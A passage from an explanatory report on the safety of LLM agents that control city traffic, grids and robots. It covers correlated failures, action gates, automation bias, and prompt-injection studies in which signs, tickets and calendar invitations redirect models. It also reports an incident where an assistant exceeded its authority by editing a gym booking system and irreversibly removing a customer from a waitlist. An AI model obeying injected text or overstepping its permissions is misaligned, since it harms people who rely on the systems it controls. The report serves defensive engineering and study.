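Now suppose a tenth of each component's errors come from mistakes in the shared list, which always mislead both. The list is then wrong with probability c = 0.001. When it is right, each component still errs for reasons of its own with probability q ≈ 0.009, which keeps its total error rate at 1%. The probability that both are wrong is

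P(both wrong) = c + (1 − c) × q² ≈ 0.00108

This is about 11 times the probability if the errors were independent. Adding a third component that reads the same list would lower the probability only to about 0.0010, whereas three independent components would all be wrong once in a million dispatches. Testing each component separately would not reveal the problem, because each still has an error rate of 1%.

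He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, describe the same effect with covariance, a measure of how strongly two failures go together. If F₁ and F₂ equal 1 when the first and second component fail, and Z records whether the shared cause is present, then

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z])

The first term is any link that remains when Z is fixed, and the second is the effect of the shared cause. In the bridge example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.00098, nearly ten times the joint failure probability of 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent.

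He and Yu suggest counting how many faults it would take to produce a wrong approval, rather than how many reviewers there are. If an action needs three approvals out of five and three reviewers read the same stale data, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can never improve this count. If three reviewers use separate sources and must all agree, a wrong approval would take three faults. The count can be wrong if the engineers' list of possible causes misses a shared one, such as a single database behind the different services two reviewers query. He and Yu support the method with proofs and simulations, not with trials in a working system.

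### A gate that shares the agent's data

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate that uses a computer model of a power grid to calculate each command's effect before releasing it. In 500 simulated attacks on a network with 14 buses (connection points), the gate released none of 421 unsafe commands. A random generator proposed the commands, so the trial doesn't measure how often an LLM would propose unsafe ones.

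The test also used the same grid model to run the gate and to decide which commands were unsafe. As Rafy acknowledges, the perfect score therefore confirms only that the software applies its own rule correctly. When the simulated lines could carry 20% less power than the gate's model assumed, the gate accepted 30.09% of unsafe commands.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026), a single-author preprint based entirely on simulation, examines what happens when the data themselves are wrong. Solar power systems raise the voltage on local lines when they export electricity, so the grid operator sometimes limits their output. In the study, groups of two to five solar systems ask to have the limit lifted. A request is safe if granting it keeps the voltage everywhere between 95% and 105% of its nominal value.

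Xia used a standard 123-bus model of a local distribution network and added 26 solar systems. The gates had no access to the simulated grid's true state and relied on the operator's measurements and records. The 1,654 requests were deliberately close to the safety limit. Safe requests would bring the highest voltage to between 104% and 104.95%, and unsafe ones to between 105.05% and 106.5%.

The first gate relies on the same data as the agent. It tests the measurements for inconsistencies, calculates the voltages after the requested change and approves the request if they stay within the limit. The second gate requires the first gate's approval and then reads four smart meters, which report through a separate channel. At each meter it checks that

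measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%

It then applies a quarter or half of the change and compares the real effect with the prediction.

The first gate approved 3% of unsafe requests when the data was uncorrupted. Xia then simulated an attacker who falsifies the data reported by the solar systems but keeps the measurements consistent enough to pass the tests.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
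|---|---|---|
| Same data as the agent | 95% | 3% |
| Same data, with the limit tightened by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Same data, after asking the solar systems again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The percentages under attack are based on 147 unsafe requests, not all 1,654. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.1% figure is 1.3% to 7.3%. Querying the solar systems again hardly helped because the attacker returned the same false values.

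Each false rejection by the second gate wastes solar power or sends a request to a human operator. Most of these rejections involved requests very close to the limit. In a version without the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those furthest from it. Most everyday requests would be even further away. The gate was stricter when it read sixteen meters instead of four, approving only 0.2% of unsafe requests under attack but rejecting 37% of safe ones.

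Independent readings must also be able to override the suspect data. Xia fed the same four readings into the operator's overall estimate of the grid. After both methods were tuned for equal false rejections, this approach approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check, because the false data outweighed the four readings. Giving all the solar data much less weight closed most of the gap, but engineers would have to suspect the right source in advance.

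### Adapted attacks and wrong records

The attacker in these tests had targeted the first gate. When Xia let the attacker adapt to the second gate, that gate approved 87% of unsafe requests in fresh cases. It measured the current voltage independently but still predicted the voltage rise partly from the solar systems' reports. Xia changed the prediction to use the operator's own commands, and the approval rate fell to 20%. The gate that fed the meter readings into the estimate still approved 78% of unsafe requests under attacks adapted to it. The attacker chose from a limited set of methods, so other attacks could raise the rate above 20%.

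Ordinary record-keeping errors also led both gates to approve unsafe requests. When the records listed a solar system on the wrong one of the line's three phases, the first gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the second 12%. The smart meters are independent of the solar data, but their phase labels come from the same records. A city would have the same problem if it checked its closure list against a camera labelled with the wrong bridge.

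### Language models in the agent's role

Xia also ran 1,500 trials in which three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) handled the requests and could use tools to read the meters. Without any gate, the models read the meters in 89% to 100% of trials. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack pushed the voltage over the limit. By contrast, a simple program that trusted the operator's estimate carried out every unsafe request.

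The models checked less reliably when the data included a note saying verification was unnecessary, a form of prompt injection. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests and Sonnet approved one. Wrong phase records led to five more violations. An enforced gate outside the agent would have prevented seven of these eight violations. Writing the checking procedure into the prompt did not clearly help. Violations from wrong phase records rose from five to seven, but the difference could be chance.

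For safe requests, the models also released only 68% to 76% of the power they could have released, while the simple program with the second gate released 96%.

In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the second gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, which went from 21 to 26 out of 328 unsafe requests, again within chance. The gate had approved nearly all of the actions that caused them. Forcing an agent to consult a checker cannot correct the checker's mistakes, but it does stop an agent that would never consult it. A program that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the call was optional and none when it was compulsory, because it could no longer release any power.

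The study covers one network, one family of models and static snapshots of the grid, and its attackers did not adapt to the models' own checks. Xia also notes that on-demand meter readings take minutes. That delay is acceptable for a solar system but too long for Ambulance 7, so the city would need a bridge sensor that reports continuously.

### A second language model as checker

Many designers have a second LLM review the first's decisions. This is inexpensive and catches some mistakes, but both models may misread the same messages. Suppose each misreads 2% of the city's dispatches, and the second misreads 40% of those the first gets wrong, because those dispatches are ambiguous. Both are then wrong on 0.8% of dispatches, 20 times the 0.04% expected if their errors were independent.

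*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Replacing both the agent and its checker with better models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for the checker to catch.

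Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The study used exam questions, which differ from dispatches, so the city would need to measure how often its agent and checker make the same mistakes on its own messages.

Voting among models is also less reliable when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that failed a question agreed on the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of the shortfall may also come from giving weak models an equal vote.

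Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

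Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on an average of 131. Most of the possible groups, 11,844 out of 17,296, had no failures. But an assessor who assumed that the programs failed independently, and so multiplied their individual failure rates, would have expected a group to fail on fewer than one input on average, an underestimate by a factor of almost 300.

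These results compare voting with an average program, and voting looks worse when compared with the best one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97 and the best single model scored 0.98. Combining different models helped more than varying the programming language or the prompt. A second model can still be useful, because the city may not know which model is best for its dispatches. In the case of the General and the Children's General, though, asking the dispatcher to confirm the destination adds information that a second reading of the same message cannot.

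### Many services on one model or provider

Two departments can buy agents from different companies and still depend on the same LLM or the same cloud provider. Suppose five city services each use a model that is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. Two or more services would be down together for about five minutes a year if they used five providers that failed independently, but all five would be down together for almost nine hours if they shared one provider.

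Each service has the same total downtime in both cases, so its own reliability figures do not show the difference. The difference affects the fallbacks, because a control room that can run one service by hand may be unable to run five at once. The same problem arises when one event stops a whole fleet, as a power cut in San Francisco did to robotaxis.

Services are more likely to fail together in an emergency, because they all send more requests at once. *SORA-ATMAS*, a framework for smart-city agents published in 2026 by Antuley, Siddiqui and colleagues, warns that suppliers' request limits could delay answers during a large emergency. It suggests keeping a model on the city's own servers as a fallback. A supplier's update to a shared model could also cause the traffic, bus and police agents to start misreading "the bridge" in the same week.

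A shared model also has advantages, because the city has only one model to test and a correction reaches every service. Five different models need five sets of evidence, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the models' errors would still overlap. Using different models is therefore most valuable where a joint failure would be worst, such as for the traffic agent and the system that takes over from it.

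### Agents that compete for roads, power and crews

City agents can also cause harm when each follows its instructions correctly and each action passes its own gate. For example, during a storm, the traffic agent may need Harbour Road for an ambulance while the water department's agent sends a crew to dig it up and the power agent cuts supply to the street to protect a substation.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four LLM agents each decide, without communicating, whether to request one unit of a limited resource in each round. With four agents and two units, three or more requests caused an overload. The larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that decided by tossing a coin would overload it in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31.25%.

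The comparison is harsher than it looks, because each agent was told to maximise its own score. The scoring rule rewarded requesting a unit when there was room and penalised holding back. If all four players used the same strategy and none could gain by changing it, each would request a unit about 65% of the time, causing an overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that. The scoring rule can therefore explain most of the smaller models' overloads, though not all of the larger models'.

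The instructions also had a large effect. In a version with three agents and one unit, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. But caution also led to long waits. Across the experiments, the longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds among agents that seldom made requests. A pumping station that waited that long would in effect be shut down, and no overload would alert an operator.

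Mori and Johnson admit that their runs varied several factors at once, so model size may not explain the difference between the groups. The experiments also used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the results show why a city should not expect separate agents to share a road sensibly without a common rule.

Mori and Johnson suggest combining an LLM's reasoning with random choices so that agents don't all act at once. Random choice suits small, repeated requests such as charging a bus. A reservation system is better for Harbour Road. An agent would have to reserve the road before acting, an ambulance would take priority over a repair, and conventional software would refuse conflicting reservations. The council would still have to decide priorities, such as whether a hospital's power supply comes before an ambulance's route.

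### What the SORA-ATMAS tests measured

SORA-ATMAS coordinates agents for weather, traffic and fire. Each agent sends its data to three LLMs (GPT, Grok and DeepSeek), which return scores between 0 and 1 for risk and trust. A central component calculates its own reference scores from the agents' sensor data and selects an LLM whose scores are close to them. It sends the other LLMs the gap between their scores and the reference, and they score the data again. Other rules link the agents. For example, the city reroutes traffic only after a weather check, and high risk scores from two agents trigger a joint response.

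The main result concerns the average distance between the LLMs' scores and the reference:

error = ½ × (|R − R_ref| + |T − T_ref|)

Here R is the risk score and T is the trust score. This error fell by about 35% on average, but each agent processed only 20 requests in each of three rounds. The LLMs received the formulas in their prompts and the size of their errors as feedback. The improvement therefore shows that their answers moved closer to the central component's answer, which could be wrong about conditions on the street.

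Antuley and colleagues also found that the central component added 21 to 92 milliseconds per request and that the system handled 13.8 to 17.2 requests a second. They measured this with three agents and synthetic requests, and their figures for six and nine agents are projections. The listed timings do not include the wait for an LLM's answer, so an operator could not expect a complete decision within 100 milliseconds.

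The tests did not measure physical safety. No signals changed, and nobody counted collisions, late ambulances or unnecessary evacuations. In the traffic test, the risk score stayed near 0.85, but under the published rules rerouting starts at 0.95, so the test shows little about the effects of rerouting. Antuley and colleagues say that their scores are proxies for real-world safety outcomes.

The design also doesn't remove shared causes of failure, because the agents and the central component use the same sensor data, much like Xia's first gate. The traffic and fire agents both depend on street cameras, so heavy rain could raise both risk scores and trigger a joint response to an emergency that doesn't exist. The system records every decision in tamper-resistant logs, which would help investigators afterwards but would not correct poor camera images. Its rules between departments and its 15-minute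 pause, which keeps alerts from switching on and off, are more useful.

### What a safety argument for several systems must add

A safety argument for one system usually assumes something about its neighbours. These assumptions can all look reasonable until someone compares them.

| System | Claim in its own safety argument | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic agent | The ambulance's route is open | The roads department records every closure at once |
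| Roads agent | Closing a lane for repairs is safe | No ambulance will need the lane |
| Power agent | Cutting supply to a street is safe | The signal cabinets have working batteries |

The safety argument for the whole city must match each assumption with a guarantee from the system concerned. If the roads department only promises to update its list within an hour, the traffic agent's claim fails. The city also has to assign responsibility for hazards that belong to no single system, such as an ambulance and a repair crew on the same road.

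The argument then has to cover everything the systems share, from sensors and records to models, providers and power supplies. Xia recommends labelling every tool output with its origin, which would let engineers find two approvals that rest on the same closure list. Software could apply He and Yu's count at run time and refuse any action supported by too few separate sources. Requiring more sources also causes more delays. If an approval needs three sources that are each unavailable 1% of the time, about 3% of requests will have to wait.

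The agent and gate also need to be tested together to estimate how often both fail. By the rule of three, 300 trials without an error would support an error rate of at most 1% for the agent, and another 300 would do the same for the gate. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one joint failure in 10,000, but only if the errors are independent. Without that assumption, the city would need about 30,000 trials of the agent and gate together, with no joint failures, to support the same figure. It should also introduce shared faults on purpose, for example by removing the bridge closure from a test copy of the list and checking whether anything stops the ambulance.

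The fallbacks also need to be tested together. If the LLM provider fails, the traffic signals may return to ordinary timings while the robotaxis pull over and the power agent hands its work to the control room. Each response may be safe alone, but the stopped cars could block Harbour Road when the operators have the least time to notice. As with the robotaxi company's routing model, the traffic engineers would need notice before the roads department changes how it records closures.

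## Hostile instructions and actions beyond the agent's authority

The attacker in Xia's grid study falsified measurements, but someone who wants to misdirect the traffic agent may only need to write a sentence where the agent will read it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text, speech or images in its input as instructions. The attacker does not need a password or a connection to the signal network, because the agent already has both.

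### How data becomes an instruction

A well-written conventional program keeps commands and data apart. If a resident types a command into the "street name" box of a web form, the program stores it as a street name. An LLM has no such separation, because the harness sends it commands and data in one continuous text. The harness can label a passage as "a report from the public, not a command", but the label is only more text, and the model may ignore it.

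Models that process images also read the words in them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes earlier work in which researchers stuck handwritten labels on objects. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified each object as whatever was written on its label. The paper also cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. A false label may cause a robot to pick up the wrong bottle, even though the label contains no instruction.

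According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), attacks can arrive through every channel by which a robot perceives its surroundings. An attacker on the network between a robot and a hosted model can also change the sensor data sent to the model or the commands it sends back.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, describes the "confused deputy" pattern, in which a person with few permissions gets a trusted program with many permissions to act for them. In an office, this may lead to a fraudulent payment, but if the program controls traffic lights, it can injure someone. The logs also look normal because the command came from the agent's own account.

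### A false repair ticket

Suppose residents of the invented city can report broken traffic lights through a web form. The agent reads these reports because a faulty junction may affect an ambulance's route. Someone submits a believable report about junction 12 and adds orders about Harbour Road, written as if they came from the control centre.

1. A dispatcher asks for a clear route for Ambulance 7, and the agent looks up open tickets along the way.
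2. The harness adds the false ticket to the model's text.
3. The model takes the passage for a new order. It requests a five-second pedestrian phase at junction 12 and an early end to the longer green.
4. The harness sends both requests with the agent's credentials.
5. The cabinet rejects the first request because it breaks the nine-second minimum. It accepts the second, since ordinary timings are always legal, and the ambulance gets stuck in the queue.

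The hazard analysis already lists ending the green light too soon as an unsafe action, so the attack adds a new cause to an existing entry. The constraint is still that the light must stay green until the ambulance has passed. If a gate outside the agent enforced that constraint using the ambulance's position, it would stop both this attack and an accidental error.

### Signs, labels and invitations

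Researchers have tried such attacks on several kinds of machine. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the table and asked three models for a plan, but did not run the plans on a robot arm.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs in simulation or still images against a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a driving agent, and a drone looking for a police car. They also placed printed signs in view of a small physical robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle.

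In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) gave hostile text labels to a simulated wheeled robot. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) placed instructions in a calendar invitation, which Google's Gemini assistant read when the user asked about upcoming meetings.

| Study | Setting | Models | Attack success (without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Robot-arm plans from photos of a real table | GPT-4o | 27.0% |
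| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% |
| | | Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Drone landing, new images | GPT-4o | 71% (0%) |
| | | InternVL2.5 | 52% (22%) |
| | Driving, new images | GPT-4o | 82% (2%) |
| | | InternVL2.5 | 51% (33%) |
| | Drone tracking, new images | GPT-4o | 91% (0%) |
| | | InternVL2.5 | 67% (15%) |
| | Physical robot car, printed signs | GPT-4o | 88% to 93% (4%) |
| | | InternVL2.5 | 42% to 54% (17%) |
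| Dorzhiev | Simulated wheeled robot | Five models | 0% to 100%, depending on model and wording |
| *Invitation Is All You Need!* | Home appliances | Gemini | Operated a boiler, windows and lights |

The figures without an attack matter because InternVL2.5 often chose the wrong action even then. In the driving test, the sign raised the model's rate of wrong choices by only 18 percentage points. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may resist such attacks better.

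A large number of trials can make results look more precise than they are. Samarakoon and colleagues ran 1,800 attack trials on each model, but these were 180 combinations of note, layout and command, each repeated ten times with the sampling temperature set to zero. Dorzhiev tested three hostile texts, running each 100 times per model. A score of 100% shows only that one text works reliably on one model.

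Larger models were not consistently more resistant in Dorzhiev's test. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed all three texts every time, and so did a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model always resisted the plainest text but always followed the other two. Because the test included only one model of each size, it can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

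Using a keyword search, Samarakoon and colleagues found that the models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. In the robot car test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. When the command included the full sorting rule instead of naming only the basket, the attack success rate rose from 19% to 32% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% for Gemini.

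*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested teams of agents and found that the software almost always executed a hostile action once a model had generated it. In one form of attack, the hostile text changed the task description that the planner, the actor and the verifier all read, so the verifier tracked progress towards the attacker's goal. With one attack strategy, the agent always returned to its proper task afterwards, so a check of the finished task could miss the damage.

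*Invitation Is All You Need!* rates the operational impact of its attack on appliances as minor because the user can easily reverse it. That reasoning does not extend to irreversible actions, such as ending a pedestrian phase while someone is still crossing.

### NRT-Bench's simulated control room

Attackers can also build up trust over several messages. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a team of five agents that operates a nuclear power plant in a text-only simulation. The agents have different roles, such as reactor operator and safety adviser, but all run on the same LLM. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of its six critical safety functions. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so no LLM has to judge the outcome.

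The attacker can send up to ten messages per session, for example posing as a regulator, a manager or a supplier, and receives a short summary of the effect after each one. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% with both GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B, and 12.1% with Gemma-4-26B. For two of the models, they also generated new attacks that could respond to the team's behaviour.

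| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| New attacks, all settings | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| New attacks, no optional guardrails | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| New attacks, all ten guardrails | 20.2% | 38.5% |
| Plant starting in normal operation, all guardrails, no adviser | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Plant starting in normal operation, all guardrails and adviser | 1.4% | 43.1% |

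Claude did best of the four models against recorded attacks but worse than GPT against new ones. The two tests used different sessions, which may explain part of the change. Still, a city that chose a model based on its results against recorded attacks might choose the one that is easier to mislead in practice.

The guardrails and the adviser helped GPT but not Claude. Lee and colleagues suspect that the guardrails react to structured requests, while Claude wrote more of its harmful messages as ordinary prose. The adviser based on Claude also approved many requests from impostors that the one based on GPT vetoed. The last two rows rest on 72 sessions per model and setting and a single random seed, so the exact figures could change. The results are still a good reason to retest a guardrail whenever the model behind it changes.

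At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 recorded sessions, and all four failed in none. Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint. If the four models had failed independently, each at its observed rate, at least one would have failed in about 55 sessions, and all four would have been very unlikely to fail in the same session. The overlap is close to what chance would produce, which is more encouraging than the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found in exam questions.

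If all four models had to approve every action, none of the recorded attacks would have worked. Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound on the benefit, because a real attacker could adapt to all four models. Requiring unanimous approval would probably also block more of the actions that the plant needs.

The study measures whether hostile messages can lead a team of agents to an unsafe decision. The simulator is too abstract to show how a real reactor would respond.

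### Exceeding authority without an attacker

An agent can also go beyond its authority when nobody is trying to mislead it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident reported in Australia in August. A user asked an AI assistant to get them a place in gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system without approval, reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal.

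The user had not asked for any of this, but the assistant could do it, and doing it achieved the goal. A description of an agent's task therefore does not limit what the agent does. The system that receives the request has to enforce the limit, and the gym's system accepted changes that its rules prohibited. The traffic agent could similarly use the maintenance command for flashing amber if its account had access to it.

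The incident involved a consumer assistant and a booking website. It does not show how often agents do this, and it provides no evidence about any city's signals or power grid, where the equipment may enforce its own limits. But it is a counterexample to the claim that "the agent will stay within its assigned task", so the city's safety argument has to hold even if the agent tries every command available to its account.

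### Defences outside the model

The agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice would rule out letting an agent change traffic signals. A city that allows it anyway could combine several defences.

| Defence | In the invented city | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can request changes only on the route of an active dispatch | Harmful requests on that route |
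| Separate networks | The ticket system cannot reach the signal cabinets | Hostile text that the agent reads and acts on |
| One-way data flow | Hardware sends detector data out for analysis and lets nothing back in | Bad advice that a person then follows |
| Signed commands | The cabinets accept only requests with a valid digital signature | A hostile request that the misled agent signs itself |
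| Limits outside the model | The cabinet enforces the nine-second minimum | Harm that nobody has written a rule against |

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old approval. For example, the agent's permission to change signals on Harbour Road should end when Ambulance 7 arrives.

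One-way hardware offers strong protection for offline analysis because no message can travel back to the signals. The traffic agent can't use this hardware, since it has to send commands to the signals.

A signature proves who sent a command and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender had a good reason. Signing the dispatch as well is more useful, because the gate could then reject any request for a longer green light that doesn't match a signed dispatch. Authentication would also have blocked another of Dorzhiev's attacks, in which a hostile program published false distance readings to the robot's internal network. It would not block a printed sign, because the genuine camera would send a correctly signed picture of it.

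The city could also have a separate model read the tickets and fill in a form with a junction number and a fault type from a fixed list. The agent that controls the signals would see only the form. An attacker could still report a fault that doesn't exist, but could no longer pass orders to the agent.

The security zones of IEC 62443 offer a way to arrange these defences. The cabinets could form one zone, the control centre another and the public web a third. The standard calls the controlled connections between zones conduits, and the conduit to the cabinets would carry only timing requests in a fixed format.

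Prompt injection can pass through a conduit that works as designed. A firewall lets the false ticket through because it is a valid ticket and the agent is supposed to read tickets. The engineers should therefore trust the agent no more than the least trusted text it reads, keep it outside the cabinets' zone and place the action gate on the conduit between the agent and that zone. The agencies' guidance recommends isolating agents and setting constraints that they cannot override. It is written partly for operators of critical infrastructure and refers them to the December 2025 guidance for governing AI in OT. But the agencies' guidance mentions neither IEC 62443 nor one-way data flow, so the city has to work out how the advice fits its zones and conduits.

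### Safety and security analyses together

Failure probabilities measured in normal use no longer apply when someone attacks the system. For example, an attacker with access to both a detector and a camera may falsify their outputs at the same time, even if the two rarely fail together by chance.

A filter that Dorzhiev built stopped all the known hostile texts but let through 58 of 570 disguised attempts, or 10.2%. Two of the 19 disguised texts accounted for all 58, one getting through in all 30 attempts and the other in 28 of 30. An attacker who found either one would keep using it, so the 10.2% average does not mean that the filter cuts the risk by a factor of ten.

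The two teams also rely on each other's assumptions. The safety argument assumes that nobody can change the nine-second limit, so the security team has to protect that setting. The security team may assume that blocking a suspicious message is harmless, but a blocked dispatch can delay an ambulance. The agencies recommend using STPA with its security extension, STPA-Sec, so both teams can work from the same list of losses and the same diagram of who controls what.

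Masking all text in the camera image stopped every attack that Samarakoon and colleagues tested, but they warn that it may impair tasks that require reading labels. A delivery robot with this protection could miss a handwritten sign saying that a bridge is closed. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene keeps the text readable, but this was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model.

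The guidance also recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. For an agent that approves purchases, this may delay a purchase by an hour. For the traffic agent, stopping during an ambulance run is dangerous, and an attacker could make it stop by sending suspicious text. The city could instead discard only the suspicious ticket and keep processing the dispatch. If the agent stopped anyway, a conventional transmitter in the ambulance would still turn the lights green.

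Updates cause a similar conflict. When someone publishes an attack that works on the city's model, the security team will want to replace the model that day, while the safety team needs time to repeat its tests. The city could decide in advance that the agent will only give advice until the new version passes those tests.

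## Human supervision as a safety measure

While the city's agent only gives advice, someone in the control centre has to catch its mistakes. The nine-agency guidance on AI in operational technology also recommends involving a person where AI controls equipment. Human supervision reduces the risk only if the person can recognise a wrong action and stop it in time.

### Four forms of supervision

Each form of supervision requires something different from the person.

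| Form | Notice | Understand | Decide | Do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A request on the screen | Which ambulance it concerns and whether the route is open | Whether to allow it | Approve or reject |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | One wrong action among many correct ones, with no prompt | What the agent is doing and what will follow | Whether to interrupt | Restore ordinary timings |
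| Remote assistance | A question from a vehicle | The scene, through the vehicle's cameras | Which answer is right | Send the answer |
| Later review | A pattern in the logs | Why the agent acted as it did | What to change | Change the software or its permissions |

The first three can prevent an accident only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time before harm

Suppose an operator takes 2 seconds to notice a request, 10 to understand it, 4 to decide and 1 to click, for a total of 17 seconds. The longer green on Harbour Road has to start 40 seconds before the ambulance arrives. If the agent requests approval a minute before arrival, the operator has 20 seconds to respond, which is just enough. But if the operator is only monitoring and the agent cuts a pedestrian phase to five seconds, 17 seconds is too long, so the cabinet's nine-second minimum has to protect pedestrians. A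 later review can take days, but it can only prevent later accidents.

If the person does nothing, monitoring lets a wrong action go ahead, while approval may prevent a correct one, which is dangerous if an ambulance is waiting for it.

### Automation bias and fluent explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other information shows that it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong advice, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

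*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) found a similar effect with an LLM. The trial gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9%, while those who received deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, although all of them had taken a course on using AI. No group worked without advice, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice but not the overall effect of having an LLM. A dispatcher under time pressure may behave differently from a doctor with a written case.

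An explanation from the model can make this worse. People who give detailed, confident answers often know the subject, so readers also judge an LLM's answers by length and fluency. But an LLM writes just as fluently when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

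In the invented city, the agent might write, "The bridge is clear, and this route saves two minutes compared with Mill Street." The operator would read the same sentence whether or not the closure list was up to date. A live picture of the bridge would be more useful because it would let the operator check whether the bridge is clear.

### Takeover time and manual skill

Someone who has been watching a machine needs time to take over from it. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured this time for 26 drivers in simulated non-emergency situations. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 26 metres in 1.9 seconds and 357 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers tend to react faster in an emergency, but they may not yet understand the situation when they retake the wheel.

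People can also lose skills they no longer practise. CISA and its partners list this among the risks of AI in industrial plants but cite no experiments. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display. For a traffic operator, the equivalent would be working out which junctions to hold, which is the task the agent takes over.

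*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations done without it afterwards. The AI was an image detector, not an LLM. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

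### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars.

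Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote workers answer questions from a car, which can use or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo told Congress in a letter that an answer normally takes seconds, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with the mayor's text messages, reported in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

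| Time | Event |
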